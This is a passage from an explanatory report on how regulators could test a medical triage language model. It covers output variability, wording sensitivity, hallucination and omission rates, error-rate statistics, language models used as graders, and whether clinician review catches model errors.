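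These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the output. They matter when two tokens are almost equally probable, because at temperature zero the software picks the more probable one, however small the gap. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that reason at length before answering are especially vulnerable, since a rounding difference at an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

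Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 replies then matched, but the model ran more slowly. A test job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 with the best version of the fix. A year later, Suzuki measured a slowdown of only 18% on a self-hosted copy of Gemma 4. Every output was identical with the fix on, even when eight senders used the server at once, whereas the verdict changed on 5 of 70 requests with it off.

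The fix works only on one hardware setup. When Suzuki moved the same software to a different model of Nvidia chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. A company that rents its model generally can't apply the fix or choose the chip, and it may not notice the variation in a short test. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on each day, but one or two verdicts differed between days, even though the model's listed version hadn't changed.

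### Sensitivity to wording

A deterministic assistant gives the same reply to identical text, but it may reply differently to "my chest hurts" and "my chest really hurts!!" In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues measured how much such differences matter. They took synthetic cancer cases and health questions from Reddit, left out those where gender was medically relevant, and altered each in nine ways that kept the clinical facts. Some versions had typos, extra spaces or capitals throughout. Others sounded anxious or dramatic, or had the patient's gender swapped or removed. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

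The models were sampling, so some advice would have changed anyway. The researchers therefore asked the original questions again and subtracted that background rate. The extra changes in advice about managing at home were:

| Alteration | Extra changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Typos | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |

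Overall accuracy did not change, but a dangerous error became more common. Across the nine alterations, the rate at which models wrongly switched a patient to managing at home rose by about 4 percentage points. The models made more of these errors for women than for men. In a separate test with simulated conversations, altering the case lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

The study has weaknesses. It used the same small language model to write the changes of tone and gender and to classify the advice, and all four models it tested are now obsolete. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds a comparison with ten doctors but also uses older models. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors' majority on 91.7% of the original questions, slightly more often than individual doctors did. Its score fell by 10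 points when the patient's language became more emotional.

The researchers then kept only the cases where the doctors' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewording. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and Qwen2.5 lost 13. Choosing the cases this way guarantees that the doctors look consistent, so it exaggerates the contrast between them and the models. The result is better evidence that the models were reacting to something other than a medical change. In this study, unlike the earlier one, rewording tended to push models towards unnecessary care, so a company can't assume that its product will err on the safe side when the wording changes.

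Newer evidence from another field suggests that the problem persists. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong. A company that compared only average accuracy on the original and paraphrased questions would have seen no difference.

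### A repeatability study for the triage assistant

Device regulators distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is agreement between results under the same conditions, such as when one nurse measures one blood sample several times on one machine. Reproducibility is agreement when specified conditions change, such as the operator, machine, site or day. For a language model, repeatability is agreement between answers to the same wording, sent to the same service in the same period. Reproducibility is agreement when conditions such as the day, server load or hosting route change. Tests of reproducibility should also vary the wording, because the person typing prepares the input, much as clinic staff prepared IDx-DR's input by taking the photographs.

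A study of the triage assistant could start with 400 clinical situations, half of them emergencies. The company would write each situation in five ways and run each version five times to measure repeatability, making 10,000 conversations. The five versions of a heart attack might be a plain report, a misspelt message in lower case, a frightened message, an offhand one, and one from somebody who learned English late. The company would then rerun part of the set on other days, at busy hours and through every hosting service it plans to use.

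Clinicians should triage the reworded versions too, and no clinician should see two versions of the same situation. If their recommendations change, the rewording probably changed the medical facts, and the company should replace that version. When the assistant asks follow-up questions, a simulated patient that improvises its answers adds its own variation to the assistant's, so each situation needs a fact sheet with fixed answers.

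### Why more runs cannot replace more cases

Suppose a tester draws n cases at random, runs each k times, and scores every run 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of the mean score is

Var(mean) = B/n + W/(nk)

B is the between-case variance, which is large when some cases are much harder than others. W is the within-case variance, the average variance between runs of the same case. Running each case k times and averaging the results reduces W to W/k but leaves B unchanged, because every run uses the same case. Averaging over n cases then divides both parts by n, so the variance of the overall average cannot fall below B/n, however large k is.

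A telephone-triage experiment gives a sense of the sizes. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 assign a level of urgency to 50 nurses' intake notes, ten times each. These were simulated cases that experts had checked. On average the model got 65.8% right, and the scores of the ten runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. That implies a W of about 50 × 0.024², or 0.029. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score with this mean is 0.658 × 0.342, or 0.225, which leaves about 0.196 for B. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the mean, would then be:

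| Design | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, once each | 50 | 6.7 |
| 50 cases, 10 times each | 500 | 6.3 |
| 50 cases, 1,000 times each | 50,000 | 6.3 |
| 500 cases, once each | 500 | 2.1 |

With m phrasings of each case and a variance P between phrasings, the formula becomes B/n + P/(nm) + W/(nmk). Extra phrasings reduce the total variance a little more than extra runs do, but neither can bring it below B/n.

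ChatGPT Health's 52% failure rate on emergencies is based on four case descriptions. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), these were the study's only unambiguous emergencies, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Each had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 responses were failures. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way if the responses came from 64 independent cases, but with only four cases, the failure rate for emergencies in general is almost unknown.

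Repeated runs can find cases that fail only sometimes, but this takes more runs than testers usually do. Suzuki points out that five identical results rule out only a change rate above 45%. The 3/n rule applies to runs as it does to cases, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% on a single case takes about 300 runs without a failure.

### Two devices with the same average

Two triage devices can both be 99% accurate even if one always fails on the same 1% of cases and the other fails 1% of the time on every case. A regulator cannot distinguish them using a test that runs each case only once.

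| | Always fails on 1% of cases | Fails 1% of the time on every case |
|---|---|---|
| First run of 1,000 cases | About 10 failures | About 10 failures |
| Second run of the same cases | The same failures | About 10 failures, nearly all on other cases |
| A failed patient asks again | The same wrong answer | The right answer 99% of the time |
| Majority vote of three runs | Still fails on 1% | Fails about 0.03% of the time |

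The consistent device puts all the risk on certain patients. If its failures are all heart attacks without chest pain, everyone who has one gets the wrong advice, however often they ask. But the company can find the fault and either correct it or exclude those patients in the labelling. With the erratic device, there is no specific group to warn, but the company can run the model several times and combine the answers, provided the errors are independent. It could show the most urgent of three recommendations, so that the device would miss an emergency only if all three runs missed it, but this would cause more false alarms. If a sore throat gets an emergency recommendation in 2% of single runs, it would get one almost 6% of the time.

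Fixing the random seed would be a poor remedy for the erratic device. Each exact message would then always get the same output, so about 1% of exact messages would fail every time, as they do with the consistent device.

GPT-5.2's errors in the telephone-triage experiment were mostly consistent. It was right every time on 28 notes, wrong every time on 12 and mixed on 10. The published figures imply that it gave the same wrong urgency level all ten times on each of the 12, so taking a majority vote would not have corrected any of them. Janiszewski and colleagues got better results from a system in which the model answers set questions from nurses' telephone guidelines and ordinary code works out the urgency. That system was right every time on 47 notes and wrong every time on none. However, the notes were written to test those same guidelines, and the system scored only 41% and 58% on two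 outside sets of cases. Clinical experts thought many of those cases gave too little information to judge without asking a further question.

### Does nondeterminism rule out authorization?

A device's performance can be standardized without its outputs being identical. If its error rates stay within known limits from day to day, its performance is standard, even if nobody can predict its next sentence. The FDA's demand for a test device with standardized performance gives some basis for arguing that outputs must be identical, but IDx-DR's results were not perfectly repeatable either.

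The FDA has not treated variation as disqualifying. Its 2024 briefing noted that makers may intend generative products to give variable outputs for the same input, and discussed how to regulate them. According to the FDA summary of the meeting, its advisory committee thought that users might need to know that outputs may not be reproducible. That advice would only matter if such a device could be authorized. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), the Paragon Institute, a think tank, argues that testing before launch is not enough for unpredictable AI, but it proposes inspecting devices with inconsistent outputs more closely after launch.

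The closest thing to a ban that Suzuki identifies is a draft European annex on drug manufacturing. It would allow only models with deterministic output and exclude language models from critical uses. The annex does not cover medical devices, and its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models.

Clinicians also give varying answers to the same question. In Gourabathina and colleagues' follow-up, individual doctors agreed with the three-doctor majority on 90.5% of the original questions. If each doctor's own vote counted towards that majority, as it seems to have, the three disagreed on more than a quarter of the questions. Five expert nurses got 94.4% of the telephone-triage notes right. These figures don't justify authorizing a worse device, but they show that patients don't get identical advice every time now. Requiring it of a model would also be the wrong test, because GPT-5.2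 would have passed on the 12 notes it always got wrong.

Evidence is harder to gather when a model's answers to the same question vary, but it can still be gathered. A regulator can still require determinism for a function that ordinary software does better, as the FDA did with UpDoc's insulin calculation.

### What limit a regulator could set

A limit on variation should apply to the model's recommendations, not their wording, since two replies can differ in every sentence and both advise the patient to go to hospital. A cap on the average rate of disagreement would be simple to write, but a model could meet it and still give inconsistent advice on emergencies, just as a model with high average accuracy can still give wrong advice.

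For the triage assistant, it would be better to cap the failure rate for each phrasing of each emergency in the test set. The regulator might require that the assistant recommend less than emergency care in no more than 1% of runs. With 200 emergencies in five phrasings and 300 runs of each, testing this would take 300,000 conversations, which is feasible for software. The rule also has to allow for chance, because a case with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well within the cap, would still fail at least once in 300 runs about a quarter of the time. Any case that fails once should therefore get a second, much longer round before the regulator counts it against the device.

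Less urgent cases can have a looser limit. If nurses who read the reworded messages switch their advice between same-day care and self-care for 8% of them, the regulator could allow the assistant the same rate. The company would report whether the changes were toward more or less urgent care, and compare the results for men and women and for fluent and less fluent writers, because a small average shift can come entirely from one group.

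The 1% and 8% figures are only illustrations. A cap on variation cannot replace a limit on the overall error rate. If a service handled 5,000 emergencies a month and had a 1% chance of giving the wrong advice in each, it would meet the cap and still give about 50 people the wrong advice every month.

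## Measuring false statements and omissions

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to make one. Both were easy to count for IDx-DR, because each patient got one result, which was right or wrong. A page of free text can contain several errors of different kinds, so the rate depends on what the tester counts as an error and which denominator the tester uses.

### Three errors in one note

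A *hallucination* is generated content that is false or unsupported by its source but presented as fact. An *omission* is clinically important content that is missing. A *reasoning error* is a conclusion that doesn't follow from facts the text states correctly.

Suppose a product listens to a consultation, writes the note and suggests an assessment. The patient, a 62-year-old smoker with a three-week cough, mentions that she has lost weight and once coughed up blood. The transcript has 100 sentences and contains 12 facts that belong in the record. The 20-sentence note includes "Chest X-ray last year was normal", although nobody mentioned an X-ray, and omits that she coughed up blood. It correctly records the smoking and the weight loss but concludes that a serious cause is unlikely, even though both facts make one more likely.

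| Error | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented X-ray | 20 sentences in the note | 5% |
| Missing blood | 100 sentences in the transcript | 1% |
| Missing blood | 12 facts that belong in the record | 8% |
| Wrong conclusion | 2 conclusions in the note | 50% |
| Any of the three | 1 note | 100% |

Every figure in the table is correct, and a company could put any of them in an application. This is one reason published rates are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47%, measured per sentence, to 61.6%. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* counted whole responses and found hallucinations in 685 of 1,876, or 37%. The tasks and models differed too, but a long response has many more chances to contain an error than a sentence does.

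### Why models make false statements, and what helps

A model generates false statements in the same way as true ones, by picking probable tokens. For a common fact, the most probable continuation is usually true. For a rare one, such as the dose of an uncommon drug in kidney failure, the model may give several numbers similar probabilities, but it still produces one. Similarly, because notes about a cough usually record whether the patient has a fever, a model summarizing a visit may write "no fever" when nobody asked the patient about it.

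Scoring can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer cost c points, a model with a probability p of being right would gain by answering only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of nine points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

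Retrieval gives the model a guideline or record to work from, which should help most with rare facts. Errors remain when the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreports the right one. A citation check compares each statement with its cited passage and flags any statement the passage doesn't support. It would catch the invented X-ray but not the missing blood, because an omission leaves no sentence to check. It would also pass a faithful summary of an outdated guideline.

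Dividing the work among several cooperating models can also help. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of advice on stroke treatment, this reduced the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. Both rates are still far too high for stroke care.

Abstention, where the model declines to answer, lowers the rate of false statements partly by changing the denominator. For example, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted how often five models referred to software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per reply (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests. As with the scope tests, a maker should report the error rate among answered questions and the share of questions the model left unanswered.

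### GPT-4's notes, sentence by sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe what they believe is the largest manual check of notes written by a language model. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups that mostly varied the prompt. The team recruited 50 doctors, and two reviewers checked each note against its transcript for unsupported sentences and for relevant transcript sentences that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The team classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

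| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was much more likely to be major than an individual omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A doctor who relied on one of these notes was therefore more likely to be misled by an omission than by a hallucination.

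The per-sentence rates also understate the risk for a whole note. The average note had 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹). A patient with four such notes would have an 82% chance of at least one hallucination in them. Real errors probably cluster in certain notes, which would lower both figures.

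The omission rate is even harder to interpret, because most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note. *OmitEHR* (2026) used a model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital records with the summaries that clinicians had written from them, and found that only 5.9% of the sentences were directly included. A summary that left out half of those would have an omission rate of just about 3% if the tester divided by every sentence in the source.

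The pooled rates don't describe any one product either. A set-up that first extracted a list of facts made 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions in its 25 notes. Of the two best set-ups, one made one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and the other made two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The improvements are impressive, but the team adjusted the prompts and measured the results on the same 25 consultations, so new consultations would probably produce more errors. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The share of errors that are major may depend less on the model. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied the same definition of "major" to AI-drafted discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital, and 10 of the 19 hallucinations met it.

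### Severe harm from advice

A tester can check a note against a transcript, but to find omissions in medical advice, the tester first needs a list of what good advice would contain. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with such lists for 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. In an early version of the benchmark, models' scores on existing tests correlated only moderately with the safety of their advice. The team has since expanded the benchmark and tested newer models.

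For the 100 cases, the researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action that scored 7 or more counted as an error, as did recommending one that scored 3 or less. Scores nearer the ends of the scale meant more serious harm. An error counted as severe only if all three raters considered it severe; otherwise it dropped to a lower tier.

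Advice from 20 language models and four clinical products that use retrieval could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction. The four clinical products had the lowest error rates. Retrieval may explain some of their lead, but those products also come with carefully written instructions, and general models improved when the researchers asked them for complete answers.

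These rates do not measure injuries. The cases were difficult referrals chosen for their clinical significance, and the grader was strict, often scoring an action as omitted when the reply only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have added. A patient using the triage assistant alone is much less able to supply what is missing.

Even so, this result and the one from GPT-4's notes both show that a company that reported only its hallucination rate in an application, the figure people most often ask for, would leave out most of the serious errors.

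The ranking of newer models can still depend on which errors are counted. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four of them on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. Claude Opus 5 invented the most entries, 3.69 per run, and Muse Spark 1.2 invented the fewest. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall. On these results, a hospital choosing between those two would prefer Gemini if it were worried about wrong drugs and GPT-5.6 if it counted all errors equally.

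### Weighting errors by severity

One way to combine errors of different severity is to give each a weight. Wu and colleagues use 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. A simple score built on those weights would be

(mild + 8 × moderate + 24 × severe) / number of cases

Wu and colleagues chose the weights because slightly changing them left the ranking of models stable. Nobody has measured whether a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. A sum can also hide severe errors, which a regulator most needs to know about. A device that makes 240 mild errors in 1,000 cases scores 0.24, the same as one that makes 10 severe errors, though only the second might kill someone.

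A weighted score is useful for comparing two versions of a product. Authorization needs a separate limit on severe errors, so that avoiding mild errors cannot offset severe ones.

The definition of "severe" needs as much care as the weight. Requiring all three raters to agree prevents one unusually anxious doctor from classifying an error as severe, but it also excludes some errors that truly are. If each rater independently recognized 90% of truly severe errors, all three would agree on only 73% of them (0.9³). A more cautious regulator could require only two of the three to agree.

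Asgari and colleagues' harm scale ranks one death as "major" and several as "catastrophic", a distinction that suits software. A fault in the triage assistant that affects everyone with a particular kind of heart attack belongs in the higher category, even if each conversation harms only one person.

### How many error-free cases are enough

Severe errors should be rare, so a test may well find none. The bound of 3/n on the true rate, already used for error-free samples, comes from a short calculation. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

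(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, a company needs about 3,000 cases without a severe error.

A single severe error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 cases to make the same claim. It should plan for this because even if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, well below the limit, a test of 3,000 cases would have a 45% chance of finding at least one error.

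For the triage assistant, the most important severe error is telling someone with an emergency to manage at home, so the 3,000 cases have to be emergencies. If 5% of ordinary conversations were emergencies, a random sample would need 60,000 conversations to include that many.

The cases must also be independent, so repeated runs and rewordings don't count as new ones. The 300,000 conversations needed to check the cap on variation come from only 200 emergencies. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for emergencies in general would be 3/200, or 1.5%. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, consisting of 100 cases and ten variations of each. Wu and colleagues report that results within a case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. The standard correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each case and ρ is the correlation. With 11 versions, the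 1,100 tasks contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases.

Finding 3,000 different emergencies is hard but possible. Hospital records contain far more than that, though someone would have to rewrite them as messages a patient might have typed.

### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations assume that the grader recognizes an error. Experts often disagree about what counts as an error, even when they only have to compare a summary with its source. In one of the datasets in *CARE* (2026), two clinicians looked for unsupported statements among the same 465 sentences. One marked 32 and the other 28, but they agreed on only 24. The hallucination rate is 5.2% if both clinicians must mark a sentence and 7.7% if one is enough.

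A company can reduce differences between graders by training them on examples and writing narrower definitions. It should also have at least two graders judge each case without seeing each other's verdicts, and publish how often their initial verdicts differed. If the company reports only the final verdicts, a reviewer can't tell whether the graders agreed easily or had to compromise on half the cases.

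Some disagreement will remain because medicine allows more than one reasonable answer. A panel should then record the range of acceptable advice, as NOHARM does by marking some actions as alternatives to each other.

### When a language model may be the judge

Doctors cannot read 300,000 conversations, so most large tests now use a second language model as the grader. The FDA's discussion paper does not rule this out. According to Innolitics, the agency wants makers to fix the methods and pass marks in advance, use scoring criteria based on guidelines or validated by experts, and choose adjudicators independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. Those expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is also considering whether qualified third parties could provide the expert adjudication.

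On this reading, a company whose device runs on an OpenAI model could not use another OpenAI model as its judge. There is good reason for this rule: in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its ranking of the tools correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' ranking. Judges from Google and Anthropic were closer to the specialists but still ranked the tools quite differently. Self-preference doesn't always decide the result, though. When Wu and colleagues compared graders, those from Anthropic and Google also rated OpenAI's models highest.

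A judge model can make the same errors as the device even if it is independent of the device's developer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 49 studies, warns that a judge and a device trained on the same data can have the same gaps in knowledge. If neither has learned that two drugs interact, the device will omit the warning and the judge will approve the answer. Even models from different companies may learn from much of the same public text. Of the 49 studies, 36 reported no test for bias in the judge.

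The same review found that agreement between judges and humans ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. The studies used different measures, so these ranges are only roughly comparable. Doctors also agree with each other much less on complex reasoning, and in one large benchmark the models agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other.

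How well a judge agrees with doctors depends heavily on how many of the clinical decisions doctors have already made. In NOHARM, doctors had decided which actions mattered and how much, so the judge only had to check whether a reply contained them. The judge's agreement with doctors on this task, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between doctors.

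Judges do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could judge if answers to patients' questions were complete. Given a random complete answer and a random incomplete one, the judges would have picked the right one 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors using the judges' scores to decide which answers to review would have had to read at least 90% of them to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, so current models may well do better, but detecting most of the severe errors in NOHARM depends on this task.

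Newer judges also tend to make mistakes that favour the device. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four of these judges with clinicians on 50 answers to questions that lacked important facts. GPT-5.5 was more lenient than the clinician 16 times and stricter once. The other three also tended to be more lenient, and combining the judges did not make their verdicts more valid.

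Using the median score from a jury of several models limits the effect of one model's unusually high or low scores. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five models score the harm in medical answers and used the median. One juror's scores for social harm averaged about twice those of the jury as a whole, and the median kept that juror from dominating. But a median can't correct an error that most jurors make. One of the five jurors had also written the answers, which the FDA's independence condition would presumably forbid.

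A lenient judge also raises the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the rate of severe errors. If the judge recognizes only a share s of severe errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × s), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the requirement from 3,000 clean cases to 6,000. The company can estimate s only by having doctors grade a sample of the same answers. Innolitics includes such a check among its conditions for using a model as judge, although the FDA wording it quotes does not mention one. The sample should contain many severe errors, because a judge could agree with doctors on 98% of ordinary answers and still miss most of the dangerous ones.

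A regulator should therefore let a language model grade answers if doctors have written the criteria for each case, the model's rate of missed severe errors is known for that task, and its developer has no stake in the result. Doctors should still read every answer it flags for a severe error and a random sample of those it passes. For the triage assistant, ordinary code can record which of the three recommendations each person received. The company needs a grader only for the free text, where a correct "get emergency care now" might be followed by a sentence that discourages the patient from going.

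### What error rate is acceptable?

Testing can't show that a model's error rate is zero. If a company tests n cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which never reaches zero. The legal standard for devices doesn't require a zero rate either, since regulators weigh probable benefits against probable risks. But a regulator can reasonably refuse to authorize a device after a single failure if it is plain enough, such as advising a patient with crushing chest pain and sweating to stay at home.

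The FDA's paper suggests several human comparators for open-ended outputs. Innolitics quotes two of them, a panel whose consensus reflects the standard of care and "a median clinician in practice". They set very different standards. Individual doctors in Gourabathina and colleagues' follow-up sometimes disagreed with the panel majority, so requiring a device to agree perfectly with a panel would hold it to a standard that those doctors did not meet.

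The median clinician's performance is a fairer standard, but it has to be measured. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. GPT-4's averages of 0.42 and 3.8 look slightly better, but different teams counted the errors, and a difference in strictness could easily explain the gap. In a fair comparison, clinicians and the model would work on the same cases with the same information, and graders wouldn't know whether a person or a machine wrote each answer.

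WSGR reports that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care people would otherwise get, which could be unaided judgement, a delayed specialist review or nothing. This comparison is appealing where doctors are scarce, but it is a very low standard. In NOHARM, a system with potential for severe harm in almost a quarter of cases would have passed because doing nothing was worse.

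An average can also hide which users benefit. Suppose the urgency of an emergency is underestimated 5% of the time when people phone a nurse and 30% of the time when they decide alone (the figures are invented). If half of the assistant's users would otherwise have phoned, the rate without the assistant is 17.5%. An assistant that errs 10% of the time lowers the overall rate but doubles the risk for everyone who would have phoned the nurse. Comparing the assistant with no care is justified only if the intended use limits the product to people who have no alternative, and if the company can show that those are the people who use it.

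The triage assistant is for any adult with new symptoms, many of whom could call a nurse or a doctor instead. Its limit should therefore have two parts. For clear emergencies, which a competent nurse almost never misses, the regulator could cap misses at 1 in 1,000 and require the 3,000 cases. For ambiguous cases, a fixed cap would mostly reflect how hard the test writers had made them, so the assistant should do no worse than nurses who triage the same cases. If the company used 600 ambiguous cases and the assistant and the nurses each erred on about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points. The regulator would have to decide before the test whether it could accept an assistant that might be three points worse than a nurse.

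## Whether human oversight catches the errors

The limits in the previous section apply to a model working alone, but many proposals would accept a weaker model if a clinician checked its output before it reached the patient. According to the FDA summary of the November 2024 meeting, the advisory committee considered a sufficiently trained human in the loop essential to safety. The discussion paper's risk grid also ranks a clinician-supervised action as lower risk than a fully autonomous one.

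The argument for relying on human oversight depends on multiplying the model's miss rate by the reviewer's. Suppose a model misses 2% of emergencies, and a nurse who reviews its recommendations catches 95% of those misses. Only 1 emergency in 1,000 would then be missed, which meets the limit suggested for the triage assistant, although the model alone misses 20 times as many. But the 95% is usually an assumption. The same committee said that training clinicians was important but not necessarily enough, and warned that humanlike text could encourage overreliance.

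### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch a model's errors only if they have enough time, the competence to recognize the errors, information that doesn't come from the model, and the willingness to disagree with it.

Hospitals buy these products largely to save time, so time for checking their output is often the first thing cut. A doctor can read a 29-sentence note in a minute or two, but checking it against a recording takes about as long as the visit did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on estimating the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, experts abandoned a correct judgement for the software's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

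Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

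The radiologists did have independent information, the mammogram itself. Pathologists who had the slide in front of them did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Someone reviewing a language model's output often has less independent information. A night doctor who reads a summary of a stranger's 200-page record cannot tell what it omits unless she opens the record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check.

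It is hard to test in a laboratory whether clinicians will overrule software, because disagreeing there has no consequences. In a hospital, a clinician who overrules the software may have to justify it to a colleague, while approving takes one click. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from long before language models in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation on an electrocardiogram in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

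### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers offered half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

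Graders scored the diagnoses and the reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. For the single most likely diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18 points. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points and diagnostic accuracy by about 37 points in the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the averages include some physicians who never read the wrong advice.

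The trial shows that trained physicians follow wrong advice, but it doesn't report what share of the errors they caught. That share can be calculated from the data in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. They answered alone, then saw the answer and citations from CORA, a model that retrieves medical texts, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

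Chanda and colleagues report that physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. However, that figure covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician had already chosen the right answer. The published counts imply another 44 in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at the outset, and in none of those did the physician end up with the right answer. The full results were:

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
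|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians therefore avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a catch rate of 34%. A regulator who used the published 64.6% as the catch rate would think they caught almost twice as many errors as they did.

Citations seem to have made physicians worse at catching CORA's errors when they found the citations convincing. Among the 48 decisions, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more persuasive anyway. The result still weakens the common assumption that showing sources is a sufficient safeguard.

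### Changing the order of work

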